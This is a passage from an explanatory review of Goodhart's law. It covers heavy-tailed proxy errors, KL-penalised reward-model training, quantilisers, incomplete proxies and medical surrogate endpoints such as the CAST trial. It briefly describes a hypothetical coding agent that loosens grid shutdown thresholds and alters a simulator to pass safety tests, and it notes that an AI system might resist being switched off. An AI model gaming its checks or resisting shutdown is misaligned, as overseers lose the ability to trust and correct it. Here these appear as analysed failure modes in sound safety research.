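With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ this is $m/2$, the same halving as the foundation's. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error ($a > b$), which guarantees that the fraction is positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra unit of true value lowers the estimate's error by 1.5 on average. The fraction is then $-0.25$, and options that score above 20 have an average true value of about $-5$. A modest sample with known true values would reveal this failure early, because the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated across all the options.

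There may be no such warning when dependence is combined with thick tails. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and options with a low true value tend to have larger errors. As the threshold $m$ rises, the average goal value falls toward zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$. Here $b$ describes the error's tail, and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. If $b$ is 3 and the smallest possible error is 1, a threshold of 20 reduces the average goal value from 1 to about 0.0025. Surprisingly, the fall is faster when the tail is thinner, because in this construction a very large error is then stronger evidence of a very low true value.

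El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an even worse example. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so by the usual checks the estimates are equally good for all options. But the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse options, and as selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

Even thin-tailed, unbiased errors can stop selection from helping. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which true values are normal with a variance of 1. Estimates are exact for any option worth more than 1 or less than −1, but for the ordinary options in between they have a normal error with a variance of 4. An ordinary option is far more likely to reach a score of 10 through error than an excellent one is to be worth 10. Very strong selection therefore yields ordinary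 options, and the average true value levels off at 1. (The paper prints a limit of 0, but among ordinary options the best ones still qualify most often. The point that the goal stops improving stands.)

### Penalising distance from a trusted starting point

One common safeguard lets the agent pursue a high proxy score but penalises it for departing from behaviour its designers already know. Kwa and colleagues study the version used to train language models with human feedback. A *reward model*, fitted to people's judgements, scores the language model's replies. Training then raises the average score minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model,

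$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the original probability of reply $x$ and $P(x)$ is the new one. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the original model, a policy can reach any average score while keeping its divergence from that model as close to zero as one likes. To construct such a policy, one picks a very high score $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This raises the average score by at least about $c$, because scores above $t$ now occur $c/t$ of the time. The main part of the divergence is $c/t$ multiplied by a logarithm that grows much more slowly than $t$, so it approaches zero as $t$ increases.

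Suppose scores exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and let $c$ be 10. When $t$ is 1,000, the average score rises by about 15 and the divergence is 0.15. When $t$ is a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is 0.0003. If the scores were exponential with a mean of 1, the same procedure would raise the average by 10, and the divergence would be about 10 however large $t$ was.

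If the true goal is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can hardly improve the goal's average. The proxy's average can therefore go to infinity while the goal's average stays about where it began, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the best policy for the penalised proxy achieves an arbitrarily high goal value as the penalty is relaxed.

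The first result shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 replies from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing useful to the kind of policy in the first result. Using the best input 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13.

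That is fairly reassuring about those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. It provides less evidence about whether the error is independent of the goal, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. Other experiments have shown that continued optimisation of a reward model can lower the target, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the error and the goal are not independent.

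A designer could also cap the score or compress its upper range to remove the heavy tail. But that creates a new proxy error if the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For instance, an agent that trades shares would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the work on tails. It argues that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or say in advance where optimisation will begin to do harm. It treats harmful selection as a plausible default and calls for a limit on optimisation. The argument for caution is sound, but not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. Measurements like those of Kwa and colleagues can provide some evidence, since a heavy-tailed error would usually make the proxy's scores heavy-tailed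 too. But these measurements can't show how the error depends on the goal, and several of the worst examples result from that dependence.

### Using the knowledge that the proxy errs

An agent might at least take account of the fact that maximising its proxy tends to go wrong. Write the true goal as $G = M + W$, where $M$ is the known proxy and $W$ is the unknown correction, equal to $-\xi$. If the agent thinks $W$ is as likely to be any given function as its negative, the corrections cancel out in expectation, and it simply maximises $M$. Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, points out that this ignores something people usually believe when they worry about proxies. They expect the policy that maximises the proxy, $\pi_M$, to do worse on the true goal than some default policy $\pi_0$, such as doing nothing unusual:

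$$E[G \mid \pi_0] > E[G \mid \pi_M].$$

Substituting $M + W$ for $G$ and rearranging gives

$$E[W \mid \pi_0] - E[W \mid \pi_M] > E[M \mid \pi_M] - E[M \mid \pi_0].$$

The right side is known and cannot be negative, because $\pi_M$ has the highest proxy score. The inequality therefore rules out more than half of the possible corrections, and the remaining ones no longer cancel out. Armstrong's example is a factory whose goal is nails and whose proxy is straight pieces of metal. An agent with this extra belief would expect turning all the world's metal into straight pieces to be bad for nail production. The restriction also becomes stronger as the agent becomes more powerful, because the agent can then push the proxy further above its default level.

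The main objection, which a reader raised in reply, is that the belief concerns only one policy, so the agent can switch to another that is nearly as extreme. For example, suppose the default policy has a proxy score of 0, the maximising policy 10 and a third policy 9. Suppose also that the agent's uncertainty about each policy's correction is normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 5. If the agent learns that the default beats the maximiser on the true goal, the default's expected goal value rises to 6.6 and the maximiser's falls to 3.4. The third policy's stays at 9, so the agent chooses it.

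The outcome changes if the agent also believes that similar policies have similar errors. If the corrections for the third policy and the maximiser have a correlation of 0.9, the third policy's expected goal value falls to about 3.1, and the default becomes the best option. So the agent can make good use of Armstrong's belief only if it already has a reasonable idea of which policies have correlated errors. The Bayesian correction also needed this kind of knowledge about the structure of the error.

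### Sampling instead of maximising

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* (2016) requires much less knowledge of the error. Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

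A quantiliser uses a distribution $\gamma$ over actions that its designers trust, such as the plans a competent human trader might come up with. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to $\gamma$. When $q$ is 1 it imitates the trader, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser.

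The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Each action that remains becomes more likely by a factor of at most $1/q$, and every other action gets probability 0, so the quantiliser's probability for any action satisfies $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. Let $c(a)$ be a cost that is never negative and that the proxy may miss completely. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million of the trader's plans would crash the market, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one of them, even if they have the highest proxy scores, in which case a maximiser would be certain to choose one.

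A KL penalty gives no comparable guarantee because it limits only the average logarithm of the change in probability, so the probabilities of very rare events can still change enormously. In the example with $t$ at 1,000, the new policy made scores above 1,000 ten million times more likely. A quantiliser with $q$ at 1% can make an outcome at most 100 times more likely.

Securing the guarantee lowers the average true value of the chosen project, even when the proxy is harmless. If the foundation picked at random from the ten projects with the highest estimates instead of taking the top one, that average would fall from 1.8 to about 1.2.

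A more serious objection is that the same number $q$ controls both how much the quantiliser can achieve and how much harm it can do. Suppose the proxy is accurate except for a hidden cost, which averages 0.01 under the trusted distribution, and that proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the largest possible expected cost from the average proxy score gives the expected goal value that the quantiliser guarantees:

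| $q$ | Average proxy score | Largest expected cost | Guaranteed goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

The best setting is around 3%, but finding it requires an estimate of the hidden cost, which the proxy leaves out. If a task needs a plan that people would produce only once in a billion attempts, $q$ must be around a billionth for a quantiliser to have a good chance of finding that plan. The bound then allows a cost up to a billion times that of the trusted distribution.

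Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. A quantiliser that makes ten decisions, each with $q$ at 10%, can make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times more likely than under the trusted distribution. Ranking complete ten-step plans and choosing once limits the factor to ten, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

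## Maximising a measure that leaves something out

Many everyday proxies leave out something people care about, which is a simpler fault than random error or a thick tail. A university department's publication count, for example, doesn't measure originality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) isolates this fault in a model where every measurement is exact.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of $n$ numbers called features, and true utility rises with each of them. Each state $s$ has a cost $C(s)$ that also rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the features. A machine changes the world step by step, from a given starting state, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

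One of their examples is a service that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total utility of 16. If the system gradually shifts attention from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and diversity and well-being reach 0.

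### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the machine has settled on a state in which some omitted feature is above its lower bound.
2. Reduce that feature slightly. The proxy doesn't depend on it, so the proxy stays the same. The cost falls, which frees some resources.
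3. Spend those resources on a small increase in a feature that the proxy does count. Because cost changes continuously, a small enough increase is affordable.
4. The proxy is now higher, so the machine had not reached the maximum after all.

This happens because the omitted features use resources and add nothing to the machine's score; the machine need not be hostile to them. The proof doesn't use true utility, so the result also covers a proxy that is only correlated with the target. If someone wants $x$ but maximises $y$ because the two usually go together, $x$ ends at its minimum.

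The second step assumes that reducing an omitted feature always frees resources, which is not true of everything people care about. Suppose a farmer's proxy is the harvest over many years, which omits soil fertility. Exhausting the soil makes large harvests harder, so a farmer who cared only about the proxy would still keep the soil fertile. In the model's terms, cost no longer rises with every feature. An omitted feature can therefore survive if the proxy causally depends on it, but only at the level that serves the proxy.

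Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two features, such as happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and true utility is $x + y$. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. The table shows the highest possible $x$ for several values of $y$.

| $y$ | Highest possible $x$ | True utility |
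|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first row is the best state overall, but a machine that maximises $x$ ends in the last row. The final part of its route is especially wasteful because it gives up two units of $y$ for a quarter of a unit of $x$. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at $x = y = 3$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at $x = y = 2$. Since utility can rise even when the omitted feature drops to zero, as it does in both cases, the theorem doesn't show by itself that maximising an incomplete proxy is harmful.

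### Compactness

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness to identify when harm is certain. It concerns the set of states that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds, and that have a true utility of at least some level $u$. This set must be closed and bounded for every $u$. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that the cost function rules out or that are worse than $u$.

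They prove that Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage. For any level of utility, maximising the proxy eventually takes true utility below that level if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. In Neth's example, if $y$ could fall to −10 instead of stopping at 0, a machine that maximised $x$ would finish with a true utility of about −5.7.

The condition tends to hold when features have diminishing returns or rising costs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from spending slightly more resources on it. In the last row of the table, the sensitivity of $y$ is 19 times that of $x$, but the machine still has no reason to move resources back. (Their recommendation service doesn't quite fit this theorem. Pushing diversity below zero would make its square larger and so use up attention, which means the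 system would stop at zero and a utility of 14.1 however low the bounds were.)

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. His example satisfies Compactness, but the world that starts at $x = y = 2$ still improves, because $y$ cannot fall below zero.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Suppose no state can have a utility below −100. Then the affordable states with a utility of at least −100 include states with less and less of everything, without end. That set is unbounded, so Compactness fails. But a lower bound on utility doesn't make a proxy safe. Neth replaces $x + y$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(x+y)})$, which is always between 0 and 1 and ranks every state as before. The machine ends in the same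 state, which is still worse than $x = y = 3$.

Compactness also cannot distinguish a good proxy from a bad one, because it doesn't involve the proxy. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is $x + y \le 5$ and true utility is $x + 2y$. Compactness fails, and maximising the proxy $y$ also maximises true utility. If the proxy were $x$, Compactness would still fail, but maximising $x$ would lead to the worst way of spending the resources.

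### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every possible state with the highest true utility. Maximising the proxy brings all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot produce the best state. The example meets this condition because $y$ is 3.32 in its best state.

*Actual Balance* requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum at the start, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum to be worse than the start. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave the world worse than it was at the start. Unlike Compactness, Actual Balance distinguishes a start at $x = y = 3$ from one at $x = y = 2$. The best state with $y = 0$ has a utility of 4.25, so the condition holds for the first start, which has a utility of 6, and fails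 for the second, which has a utility of 4.

The two conditions correspond to two kinds of loss. The proxy's *ideal loss* is how far its result falls short of the best possible state, which is 2.4 in the example. Discovering and maximising true utility is worthwhile if the effort uses up less utility than that. The *actual loss* is how far the result falls below the starting state. It is 1.75 when starting from $x = y = 3$ and −0.25 (a gain) when starting from $x = y = 2$.

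Given the theorem about omitted features, Actual Balance implies harm almost immediately, so most of the argument is about whether the condition holds in the real world. Neth finds it plausible that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. He suggests that a department with no significant papers would be worse off than it is now, however many papers it published. That seems right for research, but the condition can fail when the present situation is very bad or when the machine has a lot of resources. If the limit in the example were 65 instead of 20, maximising $x$ alone would produce a utility of 6, no worse than the start at $x = y = 3$, because enough $x$ can make up for having no $y$. If utility were $x$ multiplied by $y$, no amount of $x$ could make up for having no $y$.

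These results describe where the machine ends up but not how long it takes to get there. A machine that starts at $x = y = 2$ might pass through a utility of 6 on its way to 4.25, so people who stopped it early would do well. The results also mostly leave out uncertainty. Neth shows that they still hold if each feature's value is replaced by its expected value, but utility then depends only on those averages, so it can't reflect whether two misfortunes are likely to occur together.

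### Proxies that mention everything

A proxy can include every feature and still be too simple. For example, it might give all features equal weight because nobody knows the right weights. Neth acknowledges that the model doesn't cover proxies like this.

How much harm wrong weights do depends on the costs. In Neth's first example, a machine whose proxy is $x + 0.5y$, which gives beauty half its true weight, reaches a true utility of 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. Even with a weight of 0.1 it reaches 5.05, compared with 4.25 when the proxy omits beauty. Rising costs protect the undervalued feature, because the first units of $y$ cost so little that even a small weight makes them worth producing. If costs are constant, this protection disappears. When the limit is $x + y \le 5$ and true utility is $x + 2y$, a machine that maximises $1.1x + y$ spends everything on $x$ and gets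 5 instead of 10, although its proxy includes both features.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up Neth's suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly always brings expected true value down to its lowest possible level, and they found a condition under which a proxy that depends on every feature can still be catastrophic.

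In a simpler version of their problem, the world has finitely many states, and a safety test limits the share of states on which the machine's values differ from people's. Their example is a railway junction where the machine controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A machine could agree with them on the first three and give the crash a value of 1. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a test that allows even one wrong state will let through some catastrophic proxy. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. If people consider some states perfect, the test can allow as many errors as there are perfect states, provided people's values take at least three different levels.

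This result shows only that such a machine could pass the test. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce a machine whose single error is about the crash, or that such an error is likely to make the machine rate the crash highest. But an average error rate is a poor measure of safety for a maximiser, because a maximiser pursues whichever state it rates highest.

### Neth's dilemma for decision theory

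In decision theory, an agent should maximise utility, and Neth asks which utility function it should use. Nobody can write down a broad function that is sensitive to everything that matters, though such a function may be correct. A narrow one, such as money, is easy to specify, but maximising it will eventually do harm if Actual Balance holds. He concludes that procedures that maximise a fixed metric are often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost–benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to identify the most effective ways of doing good.

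The dilemma is most serious for features that nobody has thought of. It is less serious for features that people can name but not measure, because an agent can maximise expected utility without observing its target. A planner who cannot measure beauty can still judge that replacing a park with a car park will reduce it, and can give it a rough weight. As the calculation with $x + 0.5y$ shows, a weight that is wrong by a factor of two may lose very little value compared with leaving the feature out. The planner does need some idea of how each action affects beauty, which feedback about happiness cannot provide. Planners can therefore use rough utility functions that fall between a complete one and a narrow one, although each of these carries some risk.

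### Testing the remedies

Neth considers three responses to the dilemma. The first is to follow the axioms of decision theory without writing down a utility function. These axioms require preferences to be consistent. For example, an agent that prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ must also prefer $a$ to $c$. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. Neth replies that a machine that maximises $x$ and ignores $y$ also satisfies them, because consistency does not limit what goals an agent can have.

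The second response is to change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved several results about this under different assumptions. The simplest result assumes that the machine holds every omitted feature constant and that the proxy correctly describes how utility depends on the remaining features. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. In Neth's example, a machine that keeps $y$ at 2 can raise $x$ to 4, which raises utility to 6.

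If the machine is free to change omitted features, in the worst case it might destroy a great deal of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$. The only policy with a guarantee is to switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which reduces an omitted feature only to put the freed resources into the proxy. If the proxy contains the features that currently have the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. People have to keep updating the proxy, and the machine must not change the world faster than they can react. For instance, when $x$ is 4 and $y$ is 2, $y$ has four times the sensitivity of $x$, so they should switch the proxy to $y$ until the two are equal.

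The strongest result combines the two ideas. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the machine holds the others constant. If utility is concave (returns don't increase) and cost is convex (marginal cost doesn't fall), this process converges to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, to know how true utility responds to each one, and to hold constant things they can't measure. He adds that the result relies on Compactness, but this point matters least because the proofs of the two weaker guarantees don't use it. His objection about measurement is stronger, though a little overstated. Choosing which features to include requires only a ranking of what matters most at the margin, and people often have one. A hungry person knows that food matters more than another coat. People can also protect a feature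 without measuring it, as a city does when it bans building in its parks. But neither method helps with a feature that nobody knows is changing.

The third response, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy and stop when true utility starts to fall. People need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Researchers have tried a similar method, early stopping, in reinforcement learning. In the example, suppose the machine uses up any spare resources before it starts to reduce $y$. Stopping at the first loss then gives a utility of 6 from the start at 2 and 6.58 from the start at 3, both much better than 4.25.

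These results depend on people noticing the loss quickly. If they stop the machine only after $y$ has fallen by one unit, they end with 5.17 and 6, and 6 is no better than where they began. Neth also points out that true utility might fall for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as a natural disaster, and that an AI system might resist being switched off. He still considers this remedy plausible for public policy. It is the most practical of the three remedies, but it works by adding feedback about the target itself. People can't know when to stop the machine if they can't tell whether the omitted feature is getting better or worse.

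### How many bits a safe proxy needs

The goals in the models so far have few features. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true goal a proxy must contain to be safe to give to a highly capable agent. A designer chooses a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward $r^*$ depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.

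A simplified version of their model shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is good, and that the agent can achieve only one outcome in 1,000. The designer ranks all the outcomes before anyone knows which are achievable, and the agent then picks the highest-ranked achievable one. We can imagine the outcomes divided at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which is achievable. To have a 90% chance of a good result, the ranking must put a good outcome first in about 900 of the groups. A ranking made without any knowledge of the goal would do so in about one. Raising that number to 900 takes at least 8.5 bits of information per group, or 8,500 bits in total, because the designer has to plan for every group even though the agent will use only one.

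The general bound has the same form:

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^{\dagger} \,\big\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\right).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. On the right, $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one outcome. $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when such an agent maximises a reward function chosen without information about the designer's goal. Marklund and colleagues call performance below $V^{\dagger}$ catastrophic. The divergence compares two biased coins with these numbers as their probabilities of heads.

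The threshold $V^{\dagger}$ is never higher than the best average reward available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its goal. Marklund and colleagues argue that such an agent is usually harmless, so in their model the danger comes from competence. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

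Marklund and colleagues illustrate how much a proxy can leave out with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. To reduce outages, it loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it then alters the simulator to pass the tests. A designer could forbid both actions, but there are too many other possible failures to list. An outcome here is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need to cover millions or billions of them.

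The figure of terabytes is open to question. In the paper's own analysis, the number of bits needed to identify a safe history depends on how rare safe histories are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one history in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out. Doing so would take a terabyte only if safe histories were rarer than one in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. That could be true if nearly all conceivable histories are meaningless noise, but a simple rule could then exclude most of the noise at once.

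The theorem doesn't allow for such rules. It assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of every other outcome's, so learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about the next. It also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are achievable. Neth's example is at the opposite extreme, since the short formula $x + y$ specifies the value of every state.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, but different cells remain independent. The bound then depends on the probability that the agent can reach a cell. They argue that grouping may not change the bound much, because similar outcomes are probably achievable in the same circumstances. If a cell's outcomes are either all achievable or all unachievable, the cell is no easier to reach than any one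 of them. But if each of 1,000 outcomes in a cell independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being achievable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the multiplier $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The bound is therefore a reason for concern about goals with little structure, but it doesn't show whether human goals are like that.

### Gaining from a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than an uninformed one. The agent begins with an equal chance of using any of the best uninformed policies. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high proxy score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. If $P_0$ is that distribution and $\hat{f}(\pi)$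 is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, the new probabilities satisfy

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)},$$

where $\lambda$ measures the optimisation pressure.

The proof uses a very poor proxy, $\hat{r} = \eta r^* + \text{noise}$, with a small positive $\eta$ and noise that is independent of the true reward. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, each policy's probability changes in proportion to its score. The noise is as likely to raise a bad policy's score as a good one's, so its effects cancel out on average, leaving a small benefit from $\eta r^*$. The average true reward rises at a rate of $\eta$ times the variance of the policies' true rewards, so some of the starting policies must be better than others. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes.

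The guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the policies' true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 adds only about 0.0001 to the average reward. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so a designer can't use it to work out how much pressure is safe for a given proxy. The proxy in the proof has independent errors, which are the kind least likely to do harm. A proxy that systematically gives worse policies higher scores would do harm even at low pressure.

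Limiting the agent also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating the proxy as the agent learns about its environment. They leave the theory for later work, but the simplified model shows why this could help so much. Once the designer knows which of the 1,000 groups is achievable, they no longer need contingency plans for the other 999, and the information needed falls from 8,500 bits to about 8.5. This works only if the designer can recognise a good outcome among the achievable ones before the agent has acted on the old proxy.

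## Surrogate endpoints in medical trials

Medical researchers can usually observe their main target by waiting long enough to count deaths. But waiting is expensive, so many trials instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a proxy that researchers can record sooner or more easily, such as blood pressure, tumour size or the number of abnormal heartbeats. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, explains that when the true endpoint is rare or comes late, using a surrogate can make a trial much smaller or shorter, and sometimes determines whether it can be run at all. Some trials have measured both the surrogate and deaths, and their results show that a plausible proxy can be badly misleading.

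### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Premature ventricular beats are extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and they are a warning sign in people who have had a heart attack. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cite studies linking them to a fourfold higher death rate. Two drugs of the 1980s, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very effectively, and doctors widely believed that this would save lives, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they reduced deaths. By 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two, according to the manufacturers' estimate in Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989).

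The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, began enrolling patients in June 1987. It tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine in patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, and only those whose premature beats fell by at least 80% could continue. Of the 2,309 patients who started this phase, 1,727 qualified, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy, the rate of premature beats, in every patient in the comparison.

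The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients, enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a 30% fall in sudden deaths. They designed their statistical test to detect only benefit, because proving harm was not an aim of the trial. An independent monitoring board required stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, although its members didn't expect to need it.

In September 1988 the board saw 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, with the groups labelled only X and Y. It considered the numbers too small to act on and chose not to find out which group was which. (A later search for unreported deaths changed the figures to 10 and 22.) The gap kept growing, and by the board's meeting in April 1989 its members knew that the excess was among the treated patients. The results for encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months, were:

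| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The combined results for all three drugs had crossed the boundary for harm. The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, although only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. According to DeMets and Friedman, weak evidence might not have changed what doctors prescribed, but waiting for stronger evidence would have put more patients at risk. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died or gone into cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Doctors had revived eight of these 89 patients.

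Too few events had occurred to judge moricizine, and its early results slightly favoured the drug, so the trial continued with moricizine alone. This time the investigators also gave some patients a placebo during the two-week trial period before the main comparison. Seventeen patients on moricizine died suddenly in those two weeks, compared with three on placebo, and the board stopped this trial too. The original CAST had no placebo group at that stage, so its main comparison left out anyone the drugs killed in the first weeks.

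### Paths around the marker

CAST's result is easier to understand with a causal diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing affects another.

```
              Damaged heart muscle
                |              |
                v              v
Drug --> Premature beats --> Death
 |                             ^
 +-----------------------------+
```

Doctors had reasoned along the middle row that the drug should reduce deaths because it reduces premature beats. But heart damage may cause both the beats and the deaths, in which case the two would be correlated even if the beats were harmless. The arrow along the bottom stands for any effect of the drug on survival that doesn't involve the beats. If that effect is harmful and outweighs the benefit of suppressing beats, the drug improves the marker but kills patients, which is known as the causal Goodhart effect.

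Exactly how the drugs in CAST increased deaths remains uncertain. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* (2025) concludes that the danger probably came from the drugs' interaction with a poor blood supply. Its evidence is that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients who had had a non-Q-wave infarction, which tends to leave more living muscle at risk of losing its blood supply, but by only 1.7 in patients who had had the other type of heart attack. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of subgroups within a trial that had few deaths.

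A treatment can also help patients without acting through the marker. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats. A trial that counted only those beats could have missed most of the benefit. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes a clearer case, a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, which causes repeated serious infections. The drug reduced the rate of those infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the body's ability to kill bacteria, a marker the trial's designers had seriously considered as the primary endpoint. If they had used it, they would have concluded that an effective drug didn't work.

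Even a marker on the causal path to the outcome can mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong time. Fleming and Powers compare two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. An hour after treatment, reteplase had restored full blood flow in 51% of patients and alteplase in 37%. But in a later trial with 15,000 patients, deaths within 30 days were no lower with reteplase (7.43%, against 7.22% with alteplase). Researchers then rechecked the blood-flow data and found that reteplase had been behind alteplase at 30 minutes (27% against 39%).

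### Prentice's criterion

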